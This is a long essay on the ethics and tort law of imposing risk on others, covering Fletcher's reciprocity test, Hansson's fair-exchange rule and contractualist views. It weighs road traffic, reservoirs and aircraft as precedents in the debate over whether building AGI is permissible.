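# Driving, factories and power plants as comparisons for the risk of building AGI

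## The argument from everyday risk

Nearly everything people do puts others in some danger. Drivers kill pedestrians, chemical works leak, and a nuclear power station can, in rare cases, contaminate a whole region. Most societies allow all of these and regulate them. Philosophers use the term *risk imposition* for exposing someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. Since the 1970s, they and legal theorists have tried to say which impositions people must put up with and which ones wrong them. The question now also applies to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers and heads of AI companies have warned that building AGI could lead to human extinction. Some defenders of building it reply that society already lives with deadly technologies, and that anyone who accepts cars has no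 principled reason to reject AGI.

Nicholas Decker briefly makes this argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay from mid-2026. He takes the danger of extinction seriously but favours building AGI anyway, partly because he thinks people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. His passage about driving addresses only deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Someone who drives to work may run somebody over, someone who plays outside may catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity, and someone who stops to talk may pass on the flu. Hardly anyone condemns these people, so Decker concludes that raising other people's chance of death cannot be enough to make an act wrong.

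The opponent of AGI can then either condemn driving as well or say that AGI is far more dangerous than driving. The second reply is an argument about numbers, and whoever makes it has, in Decker's words, "acceded to consequentialism", the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. A consequentialist cannot rule out a gamble with human survival in advance, because whether it is right depends on the odds and the stakes.

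Most philosophers who write about risk would agree that risk alone does not make an act wrong. Whether that leaves consequentialism as the only option is a separate question.

### Why a right against all risk fails

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights-violating harm also violates a right. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson worked out what follows if it does in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). My right not to be killed by you would cover every act of yours that raises the chance that you will kill me, however slightly, so neither you nor anyone else could drive a car in the town where I live. Hansson concludes that so strict a right would make human society impossible.

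The same holds for very large harms. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that crossing a street carries some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. His example is Sarajevo in 1914, where a few wrong turns and chance meetings led to the First World War. Häggström thinks the AI companies are acting impermissibly, but he grants that a new model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation would hardly be cause for concern. He and Decker agree on this point.

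An obvious repair is to say that the right applies only above some probability of harm. Nozick objected to this too. Traditional theories of rights hold that even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain to occur, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. Hansson notes that a theory may treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small harm. But he thinks a weaker form of the objection survives, because these theories protect each person against others without compromise and provide no way to decide where a compromise should fall.

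A cut-off that applies to one act at a time also lets risks pile up. Häggström illustrates this with a figure of 2%, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in 2023 as the extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development. If each new model from each company could use up the full 2%, and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ. That falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. (Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so the arithmetic counts against a careless use of it and not against Aaronson.)

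Hansson comes close to conceding Decker's point in *Risk*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007, revised 2022). A deontologist has to separate reasonable risks from unreasonable ones, which seems to require probabilities or the size of benefits, neither of which is part of deontological theory itself. Some philosophers went further in the 1980s and argued that the problem has no solution.

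### Consent and the veto

Surgeons may do dangerous things to patients who agree to them, so consent seems to allow some risks without giving up the right. Häggström opens with a case where consent settles the matter. A taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger says no, which is enough to rule out the jump. When Häggström wrote, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believed to be at stake for their consent.

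The passenger's veto does not extend to a whole city, though. If driving requires the actual consent of everyone it endangers, any resident can forbid it, and the driver can forbid the resident to heat a house with coal, because the smoke endangers the driver's health. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this, even though it means he can't use the simplest argument against the AI companies. Giving each person a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people, and it would have stopped much of the technical progress that made societies rich. But any weaker rule exposes some people to risks they never agreed to.

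Some contract theorists replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, and ask what people would agree to if they did not yet know their place in society. The answer depends on how such people would choose under uncertainty. John Rawls thought they would pick the arrangement whose worst position is as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would pick the one with the highest average prospects. These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same hazard, and Hansson sees no single rule that all the parties could be expected to share. If one assumes a rule, that rule already determines the verdict, so the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

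Häggström asks instead for collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and he wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed. His reasons are the risk of extinction and his expectation that even successful AGI would upend the labour market and transform every part of society. The demand is reasonable, and driving arguably meets it, since elected legislatures license drivers and set speed limits. But a majority vote does not secure the consent of the people who lost it or of people in other countries. Defenders of the arrangement still have to show that it treats the outvoted fairly.

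### Fletcher's two tests

Courts had to deal with that problem long before philosophers did, because accident victims sue. Tort law decides when someone who injures another must pay for it. George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that it contains two rival ways of thinking. They use different tests to identify *background risks*, the level of risk that people have to bear without compensation as part of living together.

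The test of reciprocity compares the risks that the two parties impose on each other. If the risks are roughly equal, the injured party bears the loss. If the defendant's risk was greater than any the victim imposed in return, or different in kind, it was nonreciprocal and the victim has a right to compensation. How useful the defendant's activity was to society does not matter. Fletcher allows for excuses, such as acting under threat, which can free a particular defendant from paying. He bases the test on a principle modeled on Rawls, that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

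The test of reasonableness compares the benefits and harms of risky conduct for society as a whole. If the benefits are greater, victims get no compensation, even those who never endangered anybody.

If two drivers collide although neither has done anything out of the ordinary, neither owes the other anything under either test. On the reciprocity view, this is because each endangered the other equally; on the reasonableness view, it is because ordinary driving does more good than harm. Since both views permit driving, someone who says "we allow driving, so we must allow this" has to say which reason carries over. Reciprocity extends the precedent only to dangers that people impose on one another, while reasonableness extends it to any danger with a large enough benefit, no matter who is endangered. Decker's argument treats reasonableness as the only available reason.

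The reasonableness and reciprocity tests give different answers when a risk is useful but runs one way. Suppose an activity brings society gains worth 100 and puts expected losses of 10 on its neighbours, who endanger no one in return. Under the reasonableness test, the surplus of 90 justifies the activity and the neighbours bear their losses. Under the reciprocity test, they receive compensation. Fletcher's own simple example of such a one-way risk is an aircraft over a house. The tests can also disagree when the risk is mutual. Two reckless drivers may endanger each other equally, so neither can complain that the other treated them unfairly, but both fail the reasonableness test because the expected harm from their driving exceeds its benefits.

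Even where risks are not reciprocal, Fletcher does not conclude that the activity must stop. He says that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, and that the individual can then claim compensation. He designed his theory to determine who bears the cost of an accident, not whether an activity may go ahead.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk unless something overrides that right. He calls the question of what can override it the exemption problem, and he approaches it by trying out rules and fixing the problems with each.

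A rule that accepts any risk bringing a greater benefit to someone takes no account of who bears the harm. A polluting plant in Sweden may easily pass, because its economic value to the whole population exceeds the total damage to health, yet the people next to it suffer all of that damage and receive only a small share of the value. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person would forbid too much, including ordinary driving. Hansson and the strangers who drive around Stockholm gain nothing from each other's driving, so each could stop the other, and the stalemate would return.

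His solution is to let people exchange permissions. Others may expose me to the risks of their driving, and in return I may expose them to the risks of mine. The practice as a whole has to benefit me, and it plausibly does benefit most people. People can also exchange permissions for different kinds of risk. A factory near your home might emit a slightly harmful chemical while making a product you never buy. A distant factory might make something you do use, and one of its neighbours might use the product made near you. Neither of you gains from the factory near your own home, but you may both gain from living in a society that permits both factories.

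A system of risk-taking can work to people's advantage and still be plainly unjust. For example, a society might protect one class of workers and expose another to serious dangers at work, leaving the second class only marginally better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry keeps this requirement and adds that such a system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities due to disease and disability.

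Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from freedom. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom to act too much. Other risks need a special justification, because generally permitting them would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed.

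Hansson's rule uses probabilities and benefits, as Decker predicts it must, but that does not make it consequentialist. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The one available repairman can go in at once, with a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion after the repair. Or the factory can vent the gas, which puts no particular risk on him but gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 probability of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not, so someone who minimises expected deaths has to send him. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to, because it would be unfair to load so much risk on one individual. Many people will think that avoiding this unfairness does not justify ten expected deaths, and Hansson claims only that refusing is not irrational. But the two sides disagree about what to do while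 accepting the same numbers, so arguing about numbers does not by itself make anyone a consequentialist. A consequentialist also believes that a big enough gain to somebody else can always make good one person's loss, which Hansson's rule denies.

This answers the form of Decker's argument, because a person can permit driving on a principle that does not permit everything and does not require adding up welfare across people. But it does not show that building AGI is wrong. The rule would allow building AGI if doing so belonged to a fair system that left each exposed person better off, and Decker's claim about immortality can be read as an attempt to show that it does.

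The rule also leaves much unspecified, and Hansson calls it preliminary. The biggest gap may be what counts as the "system". If it is modern technology as a whole, a new hazard can be justified by the benefits of vaccines and electricity, which people would have had without it. If each hazard has to be justified on its own, the factory next door again fails the test. Comparing particular hazards requires a more concrete criterion.

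### Four features

The arguments so far suggest four things that can make a risk tolerable to the people under it:

- The risk is shared when the people exposed to it impose it on one another in roughly equal degree.
- It is small for each person when no individual's chance of death or serious injury from it rises much above the ordinary dangers of life.
- People can get away from it when they can avoid the exposure at a cost that is reasonable to ask of them.
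- Those exposed to it benefit when the activity, or the wider exchange of risks that it belongs to, leaves each of them with better prospects than they would otherwise have had.

The first is Fletcher's reciprocity. The second keeps the sensible part of the idea of a cut-off and also explains the unease about the repairman. The third preserves a role for consent without giving anyone a veto, because someone who can leave does not need to stop the activity for everybody else. The fourth comes from Hansson.

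Ordinary drivers are excused because they share risk in the sense that each endangers the others. The taxi driver at the bridge would die along with the passengers, but only the driver creates the danger. A hazard can likewise threaten every human being, including the people who build it, without being shared in that sense.

These features can vary independently. Who creates a danger does not determine how large it is, and neither fact determines who profits or who can leave. Motorists and ballplayers both impose risks on each other, as Fletcher observes, though the risks among motorists are sometimes grave and those among ballplayers minimal. A householder under a flight path faces a very small risk and may benefit from air travel, but poses no threat to the aircraft and can escape only by moving house. The neighbour of Hansson's factory also faces a small risk, but gets nothing from the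 product. The taxi passengers can refuse, so it matters a great deal that the driver asks them. A 1% chance of death is enormous for a single ride, and they would gain only five minutes.

The lack of reciprocity, a large benefit or an easy exit does not show that a hazard is wrong. Air travel continues even though it exposes people in the houses below to a risk they do not impose in return, and in Fletcher's scheme compensation takes the place of reciprocity. A large benefit might make up for a risk that is hard to escape, or an easy exit might make up for a small benefit. Neither Fletcher nor Hansson says how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another.

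## Motoring: a risk that drivers impose on one another

Driving fits Fletcher's reciprocity test better than almost any other activity. Motorists who share a road can all kill one another, and in Fletcher's words each "contributes as much to the community of risk as he suffers" from the rest. He describes the reasoning as a strategy of waiver. Someone who chooses to drive gives up a little security to travel faster, and so has no grounds to complain when others do the same.

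This explains why careful drivers who collide owe each other nothing, and why a careless driver has to pay. A motorist who speeds or reads messages while driving creates more danger than other drivers do, and Fletcher takes negligence to be that excess danger. He sees little point in making careful drivers pay each other, because that would only replace the risk of injury with the risk of liability.

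Even drivers and motorcyclists impose only roughly equal risks on one another. Motorcyclists made up 16% of US road deaths in 2025, although motorcycles covered only 0.7% of the miles, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP. Motorcyclists bear much more danger than they create, while drivers of heavy pickup trucks bear less than they create. Fletcher asks only that the risks be roughly equal, and he admits that it is hard to say when a difference becomes too large.

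### One trip, one year, one lifetime

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 1.16 million people died on the roads worldwide in 2025, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Since 2011, the death rate per person has fallen by 21%. The number of deaths has fallen by 9%, according to the road-safety charity iRAP's *WHO new data*, while the number of vehicles has grown by more than a billion. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the average person's chance of dying on the road in 2025 was roughly 1 in 7,000.

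The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 36,640 US traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Only one earlier year had a lower rate. The agency's November 2026 release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

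Driving looks more dangerous over longer periods. At the 2025 rate, a ten-mile trip carries a chance of about 1 in 9 million that somebody dies, inside the vehicle or outside it. Individual risk, meaning the chance that a hazard kills one particular person, usually over a year, averaged about 1 in 9,300 for the country's 340 million people. If that rate held for an eighty-year life, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − 1/9,300)⁸⁰, or about 0.86% (1 in 117). According to the WHO, road traffic injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29.

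The risk of a single trip is the right measure for judging whether one motorist wrongs anyone by driving. But a legislature deciding whether to permit driving has to consider the lifetime risk, because people are exposed to everyone's driving throughout their lives. Häggström's arithmetic about repeated AI releases applies here too. If a society approved each trip separately because its risk was negligible, it would set no limit on the total risk.

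These averages cover both careful and careless driving. The US National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* lists speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and fatigue among the leading causes of traffic deaths. Some of these deaths therefore come from driving that exceeds Fletcher's shared level of risk, and sober, attentive drivers impose less risk on each other than the averages suggest.

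### People who do not drive

Pedestrians hardly endanger motorists, yet drivers in the United States killed 6,529 pedestrians and 1,148 cyclists in 2025, together 21% of road deaths, according to NHTSA data reported by TRIP. In the European Union, pedestrians account for 18% of road deaths and cyclists for 9%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* (2026). *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023), from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that pedestrians made up 23% of road deaths worldwide in 2021 (about 274,000) and cyclists 6% (about 71,000). It attributes only 30% to people in cars and other light four-wheeled vehicles.

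The exchange of risk on American roads has become less equal over the past decade. Pedestrians rose from 15.5% of US road deaths in 2015 to 18% in 2023 and 2024, Smart Cities Dive reports, and SUVs, pickups and vans accounted for just over half of pedestrian deaths in 2024.

Fletcher lists motoring with air pollution and oil spills among the useful activities that impose nonreciprocal risks on the people around them. He also discusses *Elmore v. American Motors*, in which the California Supreme Court let bystanders sue a carmaker over a defective vehicle, partly because bystanders cannot protect themselves against such defects. Fletcher sees the underlying question as whether motorists as a group should pay more for their cars so that pedestrians can recover their losses. On the reciprocity view they should, and a pedestrian has a claim even against a careful driver. Fletcher thought American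 courts mostly preferred the reasonableness test, under which a pedestrian hit by a careful driver bears the loss because careful driving is useful.

One way to defend the claim that motoring risks are reciprocal is to consider whole lives. Most adults in rich countries walk on some days and drive on others, so they impose on other pedestrians the same risk that they face when walking. This argument leaves out people who never drive, such as a blind person or a child who dies at eight. Another way is to define the activity more broadly. Fletcher asks whether a car and a bicycle create risks of the same kind, and says that choosing the level of abstraction is a matter of judgement. If both are classed as "road use", the risks become reciprocal by definition, although the cyclist still creates very little of the danger.

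Poor countries have so few vehicles that most of the people at risk from motoring can't be imposing a similar risk on anyone. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and less than 1% of its motor vehicles, but 13% of road deaths. High-income countries have 16% of the people, 28% of the vehicles and 8% of the deaths. The Argentine road-safety group Luchemos por la Vida gives these shares from WHO's 2023 report. These shares imply a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 4,600 for someone in a low-income country and about 1 in 13,000 for someone in a high-income one. They also imply at least 45 times as many deaths per vehicle in low-income countries as in high-income ones. The gap also widened in places in the decade to 2021, when deaths rose by 17% in WHO's African region and fell by 36% in its European region.

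For people who never drive, the justification for exposing them to the risk of traffic has to come from the benefits they get from it. They eat food that lorries deliver, and an ambulance may one day save their lives. In Hansson's terms, they accept a risk from vehicles as part of an exchange that leaves them better off.

But the benefits of lorries and ambulances justify only those vehicles, because non-drivers could still have them if private motoring were illegal. To defend private motoring to non-drivers, one has to show that they gain from it too, perhaps because nurses and shopkeepers drive to work. This is plausible in a town laid out for cars, though the layout itself results from motoring. It is much less plausible for someone who lives beside a trunk road in a country with few ambulances and little to deliver. The benefit to non-drivers tends to be smallest in the places where reciprocity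 is also weakest.

### A gamble that is good for each person

Contractualist philosophers have tried to work out what would justify a risk like this to everyone exposed to it. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. On this view, it is therefore wrong to kill one man to spare ten million others slight discomfort.

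Driving looks hard to defend on this theory. Each motorist would lose time, money and convenience under a ban, but thousands of people will die if driving is allowed, and dying is a heavier burden than losing the use of a car.

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends such practices by assessing complaints *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be harmed. A person's complaint against a risk of death is then their complaint against certain death, discounted by how unlikely they are to die. Korbinian Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the example on which Frick builds his case and then criticises that case.

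A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives any one child, say Ann, a score of 8, and the second gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell each family afterwards that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child. A third vaccine cures 999,000 children but is certain not to save the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know. About as many children die as with the second vaccine, but Frick rejects the third in favour of the paralysing one, because the doctors could not tell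 the families of those 1,000 that it was the best choice for their child.

The argument also applies to driving if motor traffic improves each person's prospects. Suppose, pessimistically, that a road death takes away the whole of a life worth 10 points, though most victims have already lived part of theirs. The American lifetime risk of 0.86% then lowers the expected value of each person's life by 0.086 points. Motor traffic therefore improves the prospects of anybody whose life without it would be worth less than about 9.91, which probably includes most Americans. This result doesn't require adding one person's convenience to another's, so it offers a second way, besides Hansson's rule, to permit driving without accepting consequentialism.

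Frick's argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which selects an option when it gives every person better prospects than every alternative does. Justifying today's roads this way therefore requires comparing them not only with having no cars, but also with alternatives such as the same roads with slower traffic and safer crossings.

The vaccine example also gives every child the same gamble, whereas motorists and lifelong pedestrians face different ones. If some people only lose by an activity, an ex ante contractualist has to compare their complaints with those of the people who gain from it. Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, makes this comparison for air travel and finds that a remote chance of injury from falling debris weighs less than the certain loss of being able to fly. The same comparison would permit driving even where some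 people gain nothing from it, which Hansson's rule would not. The argument depends heavily on each person's risk being small, so someone with no car and a yearly risk of 1 in 4,600 has a better case against the motorists than the average American would.

### The complaint of those who die

Sophia Reibetanz thinks this discounting is a mistake. She argues that if people know a principle will harm somebody, they should give that person's complaint full weight, even if they don't yet know who it is. This is the *ex post* view. Endörfer limits it to foreseeable harms. In the simplest case, a harm is foreseeable if at least *n* people each face about a 1 in *n* chance of it. Road deaths pass that threshold tens of thousands of times over in the United States alone. Unless something else reduces the burden on the victims, the ex post view forbids driving, and Elizabeth Ashford objects that it would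 also make ordinary life extremely burdensome.

Rüger accepts that the ex post view needs amending but thinks Frick's view has a worse fault, because its verdicts can change with what people know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose cracking glass will disfigure the occupants and leave them at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualism requires you to save her.

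If the boxes were opaque, nobody would know who was in which. A shot at the ordinary box would then leave each hostage with an expected score of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shots at the other boxes would leave each with (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26, or about 9.52. On Frick's view, you should now let one hostage die to spare the others a lesser injury. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should justify that.

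Road deaths resemble the opaque boxes. If someone could work out in January which Americans would die in traffic by December, the ex ante justification to those people would fail, even though the cars, roads and drivers had not changed. Officials already have some of that information, since they can see at which junctions people die and which neighbourhoods lack pavements. As the information improves, it becomes less true that everyone faces the same small risk.

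Other contractualists have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks everyone has to live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead discounts complaints by objective chances rather than by what people know. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist.

Barbara Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) argues that contractualists cannot avoid aggregation. Fried thinks any rule for everyday risky conduct has to trade freedom of action against expected harm, and that this trade must take into account how many people are affected. Small benefits to many people will therefore sometimes justify a serious risk to one. If she is right, Decker's claim holds for driving at least to the extent that the permission to drive depends on adding up benefits across people.

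Speed limits seem to support her. A higher limit saves many people a few minutes each but kills a few more people. Frick can describe the limit as a trade each person makes between their own time and safety, but this fits only when the same person saves the time and bears the risk. It fits motorists far better than people who live along the road.

Compensation is another problem for Frick's view. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Each person under the flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would make up for it. A promise to pay $500,000 to whoever gets hurt is therefore worth 50 cents to each person in advance. If the airlines instead gave everyone a dollar beforehand and paid victims nothing afterward, each person's expected payment would be higher, so anyone who considers only people's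 prospects has to prefer the dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid. Taking people's dislike of risk into account only raises the advance payment needed to outweigh the promise.

A pedestrian without a car is in much the same position as Jeb. Endörfer concludes that the ex post view better explains why such people should get real compensation after the event, and that even this view can permit a dangerous but useful activity if the compensation is high enough. That is a good answer for the loss of an arm, but no sum can make a dead pedestrian as well off as before, and the money can only go to the people left behind.

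### The conditions on driving

Even the ex ante view sets conditions on driving. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people may reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. If traffic at 30 km/h serves a residential street nearly as well as traffic at 50 km/h, the residents can object to the faster traffic, however small the risk to each of them.

Legislators imposed many of these conditions only after many people had died. Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 required drivers to hold a licence but not to pass a test. The Road Traffic Act 1930 required motorists to insure themselves against injuring other people, but it also abolished the speed limit for private cars. More than 7,000 people were dying on British roads each year when Parliament passed a further act in 1934, which introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and a compulsory test for new drivers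 from 1935. The United States had no general federal safety standards for new vehicles until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Legislators could learn this way because road deaths, unlike extinction, leave a society that can change its rules.

Licences and drink-driving laws keep drivers from imposing much more risk on others than others impose on them. Speed limits matter most to people outside the car. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), every 1% rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, and the risk of death for a pedestrian hit by the front of a car rises 4.5 times between 50 and 65 km/h. Seat belts can halve an occupant's risk of death but don't protect pedestrians. Vehicle standards such as electronic stability control protect both occupants and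 pedestrians, and WHO is working on gaps in the rules for newer vehicles, including driverless cars.

Compulsory insurance gives victims some of the compensation that Fletcher thought people should receive for risks they do not impose in return, but it does so unevenly. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) compare two twenty-year-olds, Amy and Bill, who each go blind in a crash that was the other driver's fault. Amy recovers her losses, but Bill gets much less for the same injury because the driver who hit him has only the minimum insurance the state requires and no other assets.

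Luck also affects which drivers are held responsible. In another of Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann's examples, David is normally careful but speeds to work one morning, hits Amy and is held responsible for blinding her. Ed drives recklessly every day and imposes far more risk over a year than David does. He never pays anything, because other people make room for him and once because a bird makes another driver swerve out of his way. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the law should charge people for creating risk, whether or not harm follows. Speeding fines and the loss of a licence already do this to a small extent.

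Many countries do not impose these conditions on driving. PAHO reports that only six countries had laws that met WHO's standards on all of speeding, drink-driving, helmets, seat belts and child restraints, and only 35 had laws covering every key vehicle safety feature. Four-fifths of the world's roads failed safety standards for pedestrians. Much of the present toll could therefore be avoided without giving up cars. Ten countries, including Japan, Norway and Venezuela, cut their road deaths by more than half between 2010 and 2021.

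Governments still aim to reduce the remaining deaths. When UN member states adopted a new declaration on road safety in July 2026, the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all road deaths were preventable "and none are acceptable". The official target is to halve deaths and serious injuries by 2030 from their 2021 level. That looks hard to reach, given that deaths fell by 9% over fourteen years. But few governments would defend a policy of accepting a million road deaths a year, so cars do not prove that society has accepted them.

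### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström's taxi driver wants to jump the opening bridge, a proposal that one can judge by the standards of driving alone. The jump has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, which is slightly more than the average American's lifetime risk of dying in traffic. The expected number of deaths is 0.04, as many as ordinary American driving causes in about 3.6 million miles.

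No defence of motoring covers this jump. Other drivers do not impose anything like a 1% risk of death on their passengers in a single manoeuvre, so the jump far exceeds Fletcher's shared level of risk. It also fails the reasonableness test. Four people save five minutes each, or twenty minutes in all, but the expected number of deaths is 0.04. If such jumps were general practice, they would kill one person for about every eight hours they saved. The jump is also a terrible bet for each passenger, since someone with forty years left to live would give up nearly five months of expected life to arrive five minutes sooner.

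Häggström's driver is merely annoyed at having to wait. Fletcher discusses a real cab driver, in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, who leapt from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians while a gunman threatened him from the running board. Fletcher considers the risk unreasonable but the driver excused, because nobody could fairly expect him to stay in the cab.

Häggström would let the same driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. The two manoeuvres differ only in their numbers, as Decker could point out, but a passenger can weigh those numbers without adding up anyone else's welfare. She need only compare the risk to herself with what she gains from the ride and with the risk other drivers ordinarily impose on her, so she can take taxis every day and still refuse the jump.

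Even if all three passengers said yes, the driver would have no right to attempt the jump. Traffic rules also protect people outside the car, and a car that fell short could land on the ship, whose crew had not been asked.

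## Reservoirs, blasting and aircraft: risks that run one way

The ship's crew below Häggström's bridge do not endanger the taxi above them. Many lawful and useful activities put people in the crew's position. A company that blasts rock for a tunnel, or flies airliners over a town, endangers neighbours who pose no such danger to it. The law seldom stops such companies, but for some of these activities it imposes *strict liability*, a duty to pay for the harm one causes even if one took reasonable care.

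American courts had long applied strict liability to blasting, crop dusting, wild animals and straying cattle, with no agreed reason for singling out these activities. Fletcher argued that the typical cases all involve nonreciprocal risk, and he applied this idea to two old disputes.

### The reservoir and the mine

In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a landowner had a reservoir built on his own land. The water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft underneath and flooded the coal mine of his neighbour, Fletcher (not the theorist). The engineers and contractors had failed to support the reservoir properly, but they were independent contractors, so the law did not hold the landowner responsible for their negligence. He also had every right to build a reservoir, but Fletcher still won the case.

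The judges gave different reasons for holding the landowner liable. Blackburn, in the lower court, held that he had brought onto his land something that would "naturally do mischief" if it escaped. Fletcher replies that the same is true of water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace, and that Blackburn would hardly have imposed the same liability for those. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land. Fletcher thinks this was closer to the right reason, because the reservoir exposed the miners to a danger they were not used to and did not regard as part of their way of life.

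He then moves the reservoir to textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs are everywhere and each owner could flood the others. Suppose there are ten owners, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a flood that does £1,000 of damage to one of the rest. Each owner expects to lose £10 a year to the others' floods if nobody is liable, or to pay £10 a year for floods from their own reservoir if everybody is strictly liable. Strict liability therefore gains them nothing on average, though it would help an owner who was flooded twice in a year. Beside the mine, strict liability moves the whole expected loss from the miner, who threatens nobody with flooding, to the man who built the reservoir. Whether a reservoir's owner has a duty to pay for a flood can therefore depend on whether the neighbours impose a similar risk in return.

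*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) is a clearer example because nobody was careless. A captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, when sailing would have been foolhardy, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still made the shipping company pay. If two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy and the hulls had scraped each other, Fletcher would have each sailor bear his own losses.

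### Aircraft over houses

The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of American case law. When Fletcher wrote, it proposed strict liability for aircraft that damage things on the ground but not for aircraft that collide in the air. Homeowners pose no danger to the planes above them, but any two planes in the same airspace could destroy each other. So a pilot who hits another plane has to pay only if somebody flew or maintained the aircraft negligently.

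A single accident can involve both mutual and one-way risks. If two careful pilots collide and the wreckage falls on a house, neither pilot owes the other compensation, but on Fletcher's account both owe it to the householder.

Under Fletcher's rule, people may continue an activity that creates a nonreciprocal risk, but however careful they are, they must compensate anyone it injures unless they have an excuse. Compensation is "a surrogate" for the equal security the victim lost. Fletcher describes this as taxing a useful activity without prohibiting it.

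Fletcher is describing risks that pass the test of reasonableness, so this permission does not extend to an activity that fails the test, even if the people it harms are compensated.

Excuses can also affect liability. In one Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody could have been expected to foresee this, and Fletcher reads the decision as excusing unavoidable ignorance.

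On this view, airlines may fly over houses on the understanding that they will pay for any they hit. Anyone who cites air travel as a precedent for a new one-way risk therefore has to accept the duty to pay for damage along with the permission to impose the risk.

### Hurd's attack on reciprocity

Fletcher's article is the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's favourite piece of legal scholarship, but in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) she calls its thesis "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent".

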